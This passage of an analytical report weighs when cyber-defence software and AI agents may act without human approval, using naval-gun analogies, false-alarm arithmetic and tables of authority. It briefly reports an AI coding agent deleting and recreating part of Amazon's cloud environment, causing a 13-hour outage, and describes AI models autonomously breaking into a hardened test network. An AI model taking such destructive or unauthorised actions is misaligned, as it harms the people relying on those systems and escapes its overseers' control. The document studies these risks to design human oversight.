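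The feature is on by default for customers with the right products and acts without approval, although administrators can exempt particular accounts. Microsoft has advertised that it takes about three minutes on average to disrupt a ransomware attack, in which malicious software encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. An analyst can undo the response from a central console. This is quick if someone notices the mistake and can still log in, but slower if the software has disabled the only on-duty administrator's account.

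Defender also has a setting that controls whether it needs approval to remove a suspicious file after investigating it. It removes the file without asking under full automation, but under semi-automation it recommends removal and waits for approval, at least for files in certain folders. Full automation has been the default for most new customers since August 2020.

In support of that default, Microsoft reported that organisations using full automation removed 40% more confirmed malware than those using lower settings. This is weak evidence that the setting made them safer, because organisations that choose full automation may differ in other ways, and the comparison leaves out legitimate files that the software removed by mistake.

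### AI agents that investigate, contain or patch

The tools described so far follow a fairly fixed sequence, but an AI agent can choose its own steps, such as searching logs for the origin of an alert, testing an explanation and proposing a response.

In practice, such agents do more investigating than acting. Microsoft sells one that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious. It can close a report it judges harmless, but leaves those it judges malicious to an analyst. Closing a report is also a decision, and if the agent closes one wrongly, the email may never get a second look.

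People normally approve patches, which are software changes that fix security flaws. Google's CodeMender agent finds flaws and writes patches for them. When Google announced it in October 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to the software's maintainers. The agent may produce a patch in minutes or hours, but review and testing before installation can take much longer. Administrators can usually undo a bad patch by restoring the earlier version, but this also brings back the flaw the patch was meant to fix.

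Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives two reasons why defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers do (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). First, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success when the malware contacts its owner, but a defender's agent often gets no such signal. Second, a failed attack may do nothing, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can take down the system it was supposed to protect.

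The danger is greatest where computers control physical equipment or support patients. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned that the wrong defensive action there could be as disruptive as the attack. He was discussing Cyber Shield, a British plan to use AI agents to find weaknesses in important networks and defend them in real time. Chismon also wants research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

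An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for letting agents do more without approval. If a person must review each patch while an attacker's agent exploits flaws as soon as it finds them, the review may only ensure that the defender loses. The article also argues that people often approve work they don't understand. Its example is a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained American government systems by having "digital escorts" in the United States make the changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes.

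This is a good argument against pretending such approval is a safeguard, but a weaker one for removing people altogether, because the escorts' employer could have hired people able to check the work.

| Response | Approval by default | Usual speed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering floods | No | Seconds | Make the rule less sensitive or switch it to recording only |
| Blocking suspected intrusions | No, once an administrator has turned blocking on | Well under a second | Change the rule or wait for the ban to expire |
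| Isolating devices and accounts | Not if the software is confident; otherwise an analyst decides | Minutes when automatic | Release the device or restore the account |
| AI agents | Usually, for changes to working systems | Minutes to hours, plus any review | Reopen the case, reverse the containment or restore the earlier software |

### How fast attackers move and people respond

Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. In CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before. An attentive analyst might contain an average intruder in that time, but the fastest breakout took 27 seconds, too little time for an analyst to contain it.

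Comparable figures for human response are harder to find. In a 2021 survey commissioned by CrowdStrike, organisations estimated that after detecting an incident they took 11 hours to investigate it and another 16 to contain it and repair the damage. The estimates are old, and CrowdStrike sells faster response. Even if response now takes a tenth of those 27 hours, that is still more than five times the average breakout time.

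AI is shortening the later stages of attacks too. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* cites a Microsoft report of 1 October 2026, which found that AI lets attackers steal data, find login details and move deeper into a network in minutes instead of days.

Defenders also have less time to patch. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, measures the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. According to The Cipher Brief, that average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. The tracker's projection of one minute by 2028 extrapolates far from a short trend, but the 2026 averages are already a serious problem for an organisation that patches once a month.

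On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using cheap AI models and agent software originally built to test defences, above all a tool called Artex. The agents search exhaustively, learn quickly from their failures and cost little to run. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC's post on incidents that took some services offline and gave attackers a foothold in other systems.

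The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these agents exploited, and it expects good security practice to prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, though future ones may be quieter. The report therefore supports fixing basic weaknesses more than it supports using autonomous agents for defence. It also strengthens the case for simple automatic limits. The agency's advice includes tests that block automated visitors and caps on how many requests an account can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

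### A hardened network with nobody defending it

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of how well AI models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulated networks and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

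Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem ended one more GPT-6 Astra run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

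The network had automated endpoint protection (security software on individual computers), but no person or AI was watching for the intrusion and responding to it. The test therefore shows that strong models could beat these particular automatic defences when nobody was monitoring the network. It does not show whether an analyst would have noticed the models during those 15 hours. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

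Several other conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking, and a setup error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. One of Windows' protections for login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation. But Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Fifteen hours is ample time for an automatic defence to respond, and enough for a good human team. It is not enough for an organisation that needs 27 hours to investigate and contain an incident, and may not be enough for one with no analysts working overnight.

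### How good are autonomous defenders?

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by research centres at the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. The study concerned agents that learn to choose among many defensive actions, so its finding is consistent with the long history of automatic filters. At the time, such agents trained by trial and error in simulated networks, which were simpler than the video games that similar AI systems had mastered.

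Lohn and colleagues noted that most work on AI for cyber defence had focused on detecting attacks and left the response to people. They gave the example of HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling computers a month later.

Language models have since replaced much of that approach. The best-known public trial is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in widely used software without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of those, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

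That is impressive for the time, but the 80% is the combined result of seven systems, and no single one did as well. The scoring penalised wrong submissions, and the organisers tested whether each patch stopped the flaw and left the program working. Such tests can miss damage to functions they don't cover, and the systems never had to patch a computer that a business was using.

Investigation was harder for the models of that period. ExCyTIn-Bench, which Microsoft researchers and others published in July 2025, tested models with 589 questions about what the attackers had done in eight simulated attacks. The models had to find the answers in 57 tables of logs. The average score was 25% and the best was 37%. By October 2025 Microsoft had reported 56% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Models have improved greatly since then, as the Zero Energy results show for attacks, so current models would probably score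 far higher.

Neither test measures how often an agent would isolate a harmless computer, which is what an organisation most needs to know before it lets one act. Suppose a company has 20,000 computers and an agent judges harmless ones correctly 99.99% of the time each day. It would still wrongly isolate about two computers a day, or 730 a year. If 12 real intrusions happened in the same year and the agent correctly isolated one computer for each, fewer than 2% of its isolations would be correct.

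Decoys may offer a way round this problem. A defender can plant fake login details where no legitimate user should look, so anyone who tries them is probably an attacker. The Straits Times reports a study by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3's chief executive promotes decoys as a cheap way to catch AI attackers, but a better attacker may learn to avoid them. Even so, isolating a device because someone on it used fake login details should cause far fewer mistakes than isolating it for unusual behaviour.

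Another company, Ensign InfoSecurity, published tests of ten leading models in August 2026. All ten broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. Containment helps most at these stages, but the Astra models' results suggest that the models' weakness at them is disappearing.

### Intrusions that spread while alerts waited

In 2013 criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that a security product from FireEye had raised alerts about the attackers' malware on 30 November, before they began sending out the data. Target's monitoring team in India passed the warning to headquarters in Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it. The malware remained until 15 December, three days after the US authorities contacted the company.

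The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. Automatic deletion might well have interrupted the theft, but the attackers installed several versions of the malware and could have tried another route, so it might not have stopped them entirely.

A 2021 attack on Ireland's health service shows the same weakness over a longer period. According to PwC's independent review, an employee opened a malicious file on 18 March. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use, but it didn't block them because it was set only to monitor. The attackers launched their ransomware 44 days later, on 14 May, forcing hospitals across the country to cancel appointments and return to paper records.

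Target had two days between the first alerts and the theft of data, and the Irish health service had six weeks, so neither needed a response within seconds. In both cases the alerts were useless because nobody took responsibility for them. Automatic blocking would have helped because it did not depend on anyone reading an alert, but a competent analyst with an hour to investigate would also have helped.

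### Defences that disabled legitimate systems

Automatic defences have also caused large failures with no attacker involved. On 21 April 2010 McAfee released virus definitions that wrongly identified a vital Windows file as malware. Its antivirus software quarantined the file on computers running a common version of Windows XP. Many of them lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away some emergency patients.

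A less dangerous failure occurred on 13 January 2023, when an update caused a Microsoft Defender rule to delete ordinary program shortcuts from people's Start menus and taskbars. The rule was meant to stop malicious code in Office documents. The programs still worked, and organisations that had set the rule to record suspicious activity without blocking it kept their shortcuts. Microsoft published a script to restore the missing shortcuts, but it worked only for certain common programs. An automatic response therefore cannot always be undone, even when the damage seems trivial.

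The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was far larger, but it came from a faulty update, not from mistaking something harmless for an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers running CrowdStrike's security software, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals. The software was set up for 20 pieces of data, and it crashed when the update made it try to read a 21st from memory it should not have accessed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers could not start until someone repaired them by hand.

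Requiring approval for each defensive action would not have prevented the crash, because the software failed before taking any. Sending the update to a few thousand computers first probably would have. McAfee's failure also began with a faulty update, but the damage came when the software quarantined a vital Windows file. An administrator asked to approve that action might have refused, at least if the request had explained what the file was.

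Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 combined the two kinds of failure. According to the company, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors. On newer servers the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. Older servers kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which identified them as bots. Websites that had told Cloudflare to block bots then turned away real people. For a while Cloudflare's engineers suspected a huge DDoS attack, which delayed their search for the faulty file.

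## Which lessons from naval guns apply to cyber defence?

The lessons from naval guns apply best to small, temporary actions inside the defender's own network, such as disconnecting one laptop. They apply less well to shutting down a vital server, and they do not support automatically striking back at an attacker's computers.

### The case for the comparison

A ship's gun fires automatically because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve the shot, and some cyber intruders also spread before anyone can approve a response. According to an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, most security teams still need a person's approval to isolate a compromised server, and the wait is 20 minutes. Intruders take an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they compromise, known as the breakout time, so a 20-minute wait would leave nine minutes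 to detect an average intruder and isolate the server. The fastest intruders would already have spread before approval came.

Software that isolates laptops also defends only its own network, acts on criteria that people set beforehand, and works under an analyst who can reverse its actions. If the Pentagon's conditions for exempting Phalanx from senior review applied to cyber tools, this software would come close to meeting them.

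Denning and Strawser's *Active Cyber Defense* takes the comparison furthest. It starts from the US military's definition of active air defence, direct action to destroy or weaken a threat, and replaces "air and missile" with "cyber". By this definition, software that blocks intrusions is active defence, like a Patriot battery. Encryption is passive, like camouflage, because it makes stolen data useless without acting against the thief.

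Aegis is a better model for defending a network than Phalanx, because its crew can set separate rules for different kinds of target. A rule such as "isolate any laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute" works like an Aegis doctrine statement. A company can leave that rule on all year and still require human approval for every other action.

### An intruder can choose what he looks like

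An anti-ship missile has to fly fast and towards the ship, so the gun can recognise it by its speed and path. An intruder using a stolen password looks like the employee it belongs to, just as an enemy jet would look friendly if it sent the correct IFF reply. Detection criteria loose enough to catch the intruder will also catch many real employees.

One response is to keep checking the user's identity after login. Denning and Strawser describe a Pentagon research programme that compared a user's typing, mouse movements and writing with their usual habits, so that the system could cut off an impostor mid-session. This might stop a thief in a hurry, but it could also cut off an employee who is typing unusually because of a sprained wrist.

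An intruder can also choose how fast to work. Kevin Mandia, whose company Armadin builds AI agents that break into networks to test them, says the agents can work at human speed to avoid defences that look for unusually rapid activity (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Lohn and colleagues also expect some automated attackers to go slowly, and point out that copying large files takes time however quickly the attacker makes decisions.

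Defenders most need speed against intruders who move fast and leave many traces, who are also the easiest for software to recognise. A slow attack is harder for automatic criteria to catch, but it gives an analyst more time. Against a patient intruder with a stolen password, automatic action is therefore more likely to target the wrong person, and the defender may not need the time it saves.

### An attacker can provoke the defence

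Many systems lock an account after three wrong passwords. An attacker who knows the usernames of a company's 5,000 employees can lock them all out with 15,000 wrong guesses, which takes 25 minutes at ten guesses a second. The employees then can't log in, even though the attacker hasn't broken into any account. If a filter blocks traffic by its source address, an attacker may be able to make it cut off the company's payment provider by forging traffic that seems to come from the provider.

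Lohn and colleagues warn that skilful attackers can manipulate an AI system's inputs to produce the wrong decision they want. Senator Gallego raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons. To fool a ship's gun, an enemy has to put something that resembles a missile in front of it, at some expense and risk. Fooling a network defence may cost almost nothing, and an attacker can keep trying from another country until an attempt succeeds.

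Estimates of how often a cyber defence makes mistakes are less reliable when attackers try to cause them. A company may find that its software wrongly isolates two laptops a week, but it measured that rate when nobody was trying to cause mistakes. The Pentagon requires testing of autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It exempts cyber tools, although they probably need such tests more than a ship's gun does.

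A cap on automatic actions would limit the damage. For example, the software might isolate up to 20 laptops an hour and need approval for any more. But an attacker who learns of the cap could provoke 20 false alarms and then begin the real attack, so the software should also call in an analyst when it reaches the cap.

### Shared services have no firing arc

A captain can see on a radar screen roughly what lies within the gun's reach, although the accidents on Missouri and Iwo Jima show that this isn't always enough. A network has no visible boundary to show what a defensive action will affect. One login server may support a hospital's patient records, pharmacy and door locks, and the analyst who isolates the server may know only about the patient records.

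Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article that favours autonomous defence, sets as its first condition that somebody must know what depends on a machine before software acts on it. Many organisations have poor records of their older and remote equipment. Automatic shutdowns there would be guesswork, although isolating an ordinary laptop might still be safe, since other people's work rarely depends on one.

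The effects can also cross borders. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, consider software that defends an electricity grid by isolating a substation or rerouting traffic. This could disrupt a neighbouring country's grid, whose operators might mistake the disruption for an attack. The scenario is hypothetical, and they note that current systems tightly restrict what software can do to a grid. However, smaller versions of the problem are common because services are shared.

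### Most actions can be undone, at a price

Isolating a laptop is reversible, unlike firing a Phalanx round, so a mistake does much less harm if an analyst corrects it quickly. If the loss from an isolated laptop is 0.25 units per working hour, releasing it after four hours limits the total to 1. If the employee's complaint waits 60 working hours, the total is 15. A company can therefore make automatic isolation safer by answering complaints faster, even if its detection doesn't improve.

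Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. A hospital can restart its records system after an hour, but by then it may have turned an ambulance away. Some actions can't usefully be undone at all. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent took part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours in December 2025, after deciding it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A defensive agent with the same permissions could make the same choice. Lohn and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that keeps malware off every computer by turning them all off.

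### There is no quiet watch

A captain can keep mistakes rare by enabling automatic fire only when an attack seems likely, but a company that filters floods of traffic cannot limit automatic filtering in this way because the floods arrive constantly.

Although attacks are constant, most hostile traffic never gets past the outer defences, and intruders reach the internal network much less often. The cyber equivalent of a ship's threat condition should therefore depend on whether someone may have got inside, and it should change which actions are automatic. The flood filter stays on throughout, but the system's authority to disconnect a whole office can wait until there is evidence of a break-in.

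Constant activity gives cyber defenders an advantage over navies because it produces more data. Navies see few real engagements, but a company can log thousands of alerts in a month. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposes recording each decision an AI system makes and asking a person whether they would have made the same one, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). As agreement approaches 100%, engineers become comfortable removing the person.

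The log is a good idea, but the agreement score could mislead. If only one alert in a thousand warrants isolation, software that never isolates anything will score 99.9% agreement with a careful analyst. A company should count missed intrusions and wrongful isolations separately, and record the harm each one caused.

### Applying the switching rule to each action

The rule for enabling a ship's gun also works for a network, with small changes to the terms. For a network, p is the share of qualifying alerts that come from a real intrusion, Lm is the loss from a successful intrusion, and Lf is the loss from acting against something harmless. The gain and the added error still measure the difference between acting automatically and waiting for approval.

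Suppose, for illustration, that Lm is 100, the gain is 0.5 and the added error is 0.05. Automatic action then pays when:

50 × p > 0.05 × Lf × (1 − p)

If wrongly isolating a laptop causes a loss of 1, automatic isolation is worthwhile when p is above 0.1%. If wrongly shutting down a vital server causes a loss of 200, automatic shutdown is worthwhile only when p is above 16.7%. It may therefore be reasonable to let the same software, with the same accuracy, isolate laptops automatically but not shut down vital servers.

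At the laptop's threshold, the software wrongly isolates 100 laptops for each intrusion it stops that a person would have missed. The agent in the earlier example of a company with 20,000 computers made only about 61 wrong isolations for each right one. On these figures it is worth having, as long as each correct isolation prevents a loss that an analyst would have been too late to prevent.

The naval rule leaves out a cost that matters more on a network. Firing at a real missile uses up only ammunition, but shutting down a server deprives the company of it even when the intruder is real. To include that cost, subtract Lf from the loss prevented:

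p × (Lm − Lf) × gain > (1 − p) × Lf × added error

The last column of the table uses this corrected version. All the values are illustrative.

| Automatic action | Lf | Pays above, by the gun's rule | Pays above, with the cost of a correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection for ten minutes | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Disable an administrator's account | 20 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
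| Disconnect an office | 50 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Shut down a vital server | 200 | 16.7% | Never |

The correction hardly matters for a laptop, but it rules out automatic shutdown of the server, because the company would lose 200 to save 100. Shutdown can still be justified if the intruder is about to wreck machinery at a loss of 1,000, because the threshold then falls to 2.4%. Software may be good at detecting intruders but unable to estimate what they could destroy, which is a good reason to leave the largest actions to a person.

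The calculation also uses the same gain for every action, but isolating one laptop does little against an intruder who already controls five, while disconnecting the office might stop him.

### Who may do what, and when

To turn these thresholds into standing orders, a company needs an estimate of p under each threat condition. Suppose that it is 0.5% in normal times, 3% when there is a specific warning (a supplier has reported a break-in, for example), and 12% once an analyst has confirmed an intruder inside the network. Comparing those figures with the last column above gives this illustrative table of authority:

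| Action | Normal | Specific warning | Confirmed intruder | Automatic action expires after | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 10 minutes | Lift the block |
| Isolate a laptop | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 4 working hours | Reconnect it from the console |
| Disable an administrator's account | Approval | Automatic | Automatic | 1 hour | Restore it from a separate emergency account |
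| Disconnect an office | Approval | Approval | Automatic | 15 minutes | Reload the saved network settings |
| Shut down a vital server | Approval | Approval | Approval | Not applicable | Restart it and check its data |

"Automatic" here means human-on-the-loop control, and "approval" means human-in-the-loop control.

The expiry times keep an unnoticed mistake from growing, but they also let an intruder wait 15 minutes for the office to reconnect, whereas a missile can't wait for a ship's gun to stop firing. The software should therefore call an analyst as soon as it disconnects an office, and the analyst should be able to extend the disconnection. The laptop's limit counts only working hours, so a laptop isolated at night stays isolated until someone arrives to examine it.

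A person should confirm that there is an intruder before the third column applies. If the software could confirm this itself, one false alarm would give it permission to disconnect an office. However, a fast intruder at three in the morning may spread before anyone confirms the intrusion. A company without night staff might accept the risk of false alarms and let the software confirm intruders for a short period, especially if its offices are empty at that hour.

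The condition should also expire, perhaps after a day, unless someone renews it. Otherwise the company could still be using the 12% estimate months after it stopped being accurate.

The company also needs a hold control that stops all new automatic actions at once. This is broader than the Phalanx's override, which disengages a single target. The hold should leave existing isolations in place, because releasing every machine could let a real intruder back onto the network along with the innocent users. An analyst can then release machines one at a time.

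An enemy attacking a ship cannot reach its hold-fire button, but an intruder with an administrator's password might use a network defence's hold control first. That control should therefore need a separate login, and preferably a second person, and should work even if the defence software has disabled the administrators' ordinary accounts. Lohn and colleagues raise a related problem. If an agent makes its decisions in a remote data centre, an attacker may be able to interfere with the messages between the agent and the network it defends.

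Finally, someone has to test the undo procedures before they are needed. A backup that nobody has ever restored may not work, in which case the table's last column is too optimistic and Lf is much larger than the company assumed.

### The case for removing approval

Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant and later Armadin, is the best-known advocate of autonomous defence. "You can't have a human in the loop," he told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025, because a human would be too slow. In *Speed Is a Trap*, Berrey (2025) quotes the remark and agrees that people can't sort through a thousand alerts in a millisecond, but calls the proposal a path to corporate catastrophe.

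Mandia's reason supports a weaker claim than the slogan. If approval takes too long, the software must be able to act without it, but an analyst can still watch, press hold and reverse mistakes. Mandia told Axios that in five years AI agents will attack and defend with "not a lot of humans in either loop", so he expects few people rather than none. He also has a stake in that forecast, since his company, Armadin, raised $189.9 million when it launched, according to SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia’s Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*.

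The same caution applies to Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which reports that attackers now use AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it, all without human involvement. It concludes that human-speed defence isn't feasible and recommends Google's own products. The finding about attackers can be true even though it helps sales. But it is mainly a reason to install updates faster, which a company can do without letting software shut down its servers.

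Buyers of security products have less reason to exaggerate, and they tend to be more specific. At a conference in March 2026, Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, said human approval was unsuitable in the long term for large-scale operations, IT Brew reported. She also cited reliability, saying that Vodafone relies least on controls that depend on people's behaviour and most on automated ones that it can prove over time. PayPal's Shaun Khalfan said that his company had removed people from "some high-confidence use cases", which is roughly in line with the table above.

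But David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, told the conference that he would not yet let an agent lead his defence, though he saw it as his job to make that possible. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx, also at the conference, argued that many organisations are not mature enough to manage more employees, let alone an AI in control of their security. Such organisations may also be the least able to respond by hand, so his argument is stronger against complex agents than against simple automatic limits.

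Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios that people should not be completely removed from the review of what agents do, because defenders need to know who was responsible for a decision and why it was made. Review after the event can meet much of that need without slowing the response, but it requires good records and someone with the authority to change the rules when reviewers find a mistake.

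### Dividing actions by whether they can be undone

The Cipher Brief's article complains about human review but also makes useful recommendations. It recommends separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, for contained and uncontained effects, and for narrow and broad consequences. Where a reviewer cannot really check the machine's work, it recommends either slowing the system until he can or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls accordingly.

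Computer Weekly's article likewise says that quick reversal is what makes automation practical on a large scale, and recommends starting with narrow permissions and widening them as confidence in the software grows. The Information Security Forum's *Why we can't let AI take the wheel of cyber defense* is closer to this position than its title implies. It recommends human-in-the-loop control by default but accepts automatic containment in the first few seconds of an attack, with a person taking over as soon as the software's confidence drops or the stakes become too high.

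Reversibility is a good first test, but it isn't enough on its own. Disconnecting an emergency department for ten minutes is technically reversible but could kill someone. Deleting a known piece of malware is usually harmless, even if nobody keeps a copy and the deletion can't be reversed. Estimating Lf for each action takes more work than sorting actions into reversible and irreversible, but it handles both cases correctly.

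Lohn and colleagues suggest basing the level of autonomy on the complexity of the action as well as the impact of a mistake. Complexity matters because it affects how well people can predict what the software will do. A rule that isolates a laptop has one possible effect, while an agent told to "restore normal service" might do many different things. They also ask whether some actions should always need human authorisation, and whether an agent might get more freedom in exceptional circumstances. The table above includes both provisions.

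### Four principles for machine-speed defence

Yazdinejad and colleagues offer the most developed scheme, in a paper published by Canada's Balsillie Papers. They argue that when software acts faster than people can, people must exercise their authority beforehand, through its design. Their four principles are:

- Autonomous action stays within limits set in advance. The operator lists the actions the software may take, the equipment it must never alter, how long an action may last without human renewal, and what the software should do if its sensors fail.
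- The software hands over to a person when it passes certain thresholds.
- It keeps tamper-resistant records that let an outside party reconstruct each decision.
- Operators whose systems affect one another agree in advance on how to notify and coordinate.

For an electricity grid, the software might isolate part of the computer network by itself, but could not change the settings of protection relays, which disconnect equipment during an electrical fault. This is similar to an Aegis doctrine statement with a list of forbidden targets, and it is the most practical part of the paper.

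Naval history supports the third principle too. Investigators could show that the Vincennes's computer had the right data about Iran Air Flight 655 because the ship had recorded it. Without the recordings, they would have had only the memories of crew members who sincerely remembered the aircraft descending.

The second principle requires the software to restrict itself and ask for help if too much time passes, its confidence is too low, the risk is too high, or the effects on outsiders are too large. This needs refining, because a single confidence threshold for every action would stop the software from isolating a laptop on weak evidence, even though doing so can be well worthwhile under the switching rule. The confidence required should rise with the harm the action could cause.

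Asking a person for authorisation will also not help if, as the paper assumes, an attack on a substation requires a response within milliseconds. The paper's alternative is a safe mode with reduced authority, so the quality of the defence in the hardest cases depends on what the software can still do in that mode. A ship has the same problem when a gun drops out of automatic mode while a missile is approaching.

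The fourth principle has no close naval equivalent, because a ship's gun rarely affects another country's infrastructure. It may be the hardest to follow, since companies would have to reveal something about their defences to neighbours, and perhaps to competitors.

### MonsterMind and striking back

The actions discussed so far all take place on the defender's own network. Retaliating against an attacker's computers is different, and the best-known proposal for automating it may never have existed.

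In August 2014 Wired published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind. It would search internet traffic for signs of foreign cyberattacks and block them automatically. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the magazine's claim that MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

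The evidence that MonsterMind could return fire is thin. *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (Zetter, 2014) reports only that Snowden suggested it could one day do so, without specifying how, and notes that it was unclear whether the programme existed at all. Snowden said it was in development when he left in 2013. The NSA declined to comment on the details, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

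The danger Snowden described applies to any system that strikes back automatically, whether or not the NSA built one. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". Attackers routinely work through other people's computers that they have hijacked. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, told Zetter that anyone building such a system would know this, but that knowing it would not make striking back less problematic.

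A ship's gun avoids this difficulty because it fires at the missile, which is dangerous whoever launched it, so the crew doesn't need to know who did. Blocking hostile traffic is similar, since a flood of it does the same damage whether it comes from a criminal's computer or a hospital's hijacked one. Striking back is more like firing at the place the missile seems to have come from, so the defender needs to know who is responsible and what else is at that location.

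Speed, the main benefit of automation, also matters much less for retaliation. Blocking an attack a minute late may be useless, but retaliation can usually wait for an investigation. In April 2011 the US authorities and a non-profit organisation disabled Coreflood, a network of more than two million hijacked computers. Denning and Strawser describe how a court allowed them to replace the criminals' control servers with their own, which sent the malware a command to stop. Restarting an infected computer also restarted the malware, but it received the same command each time it contacted the new servers. The network was seven years old by then, so the time spent obtaining a court order made little difference.

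Even careful action outside one's own network can go wrong. Zetter mentions that a Microsoft operation against two networks of hijacked computers also disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains. People planned that operation in advance, and software deciding in seconds would have had less chance to check who else used those domains.

The law also treats the two kinds of action differently. A company can generally disconnect its own equipment, subject to its contracts and to privacy and safety rules. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access or damage other people's computers without authorisation, with no exception for a victim who retaliates. British law is similar. Even a company that knows who attacked it has to go to the police or a court.

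Governments have more freedom, but not enough to make automatic retaliation safe. A state that suffers an unlawful cyberattack may take countermeasures, but only against the state responsible. Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, and they are meant to make the responsible state stop. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and most cyberattacks fall far short of that threshold. If software retaliates against the wrong country, the state using it could therefore be acting unlawfully and give that country grounds to respond.

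*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) compares cyber conflict with Cold War decisions about who could use nuclear weapons. American leaders considered authorising lower-level commanders to use them under carefully prescribed conditions, and sometimes did so, partly because a war might move too fast for anyone to ask permission. Those commanders could still doubt a warning that met all the conditions, but automatic retaliation would remove that safeguard.

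### What the Pentagon's cyber exclusion leaves unsettled

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons would not govern a military system like MonsterMind, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. It does cover non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so it applies to an autonomous weapon that disables a radar by jamming it, although such a weapon may escape the senior review. A cyber tool that disables the same radar by corrupting its software is not covered.

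The law of armed conflict and other rules, some of them secret, still govern military cyber operations. But the directive does not specify whether an autonomous cyber tool needs an operator who can stop it, how much human judgment is appropriate, or who must approve the tool before use. The same exclusion covers a tool that isolates an infected laptop at a Pentagon office and one that damages a server abroad, although the first hardly needs a senior review and the second seems to need one more than a Phalanx does.

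The gap could even affect a ship's gun. The directive requires autonomous weapons to have appropriate cybersecurity, but does not specify whether security software may act against the weapon's own computers without approval. If such software mistakenly flagged the computer controlling a Phalanx as taken over by an intruder, it might isolate that computer while a missile was approaching. The gun might then fail to fire even though the captain had put it in automatic mode with the right criteria and a sailor at the console.
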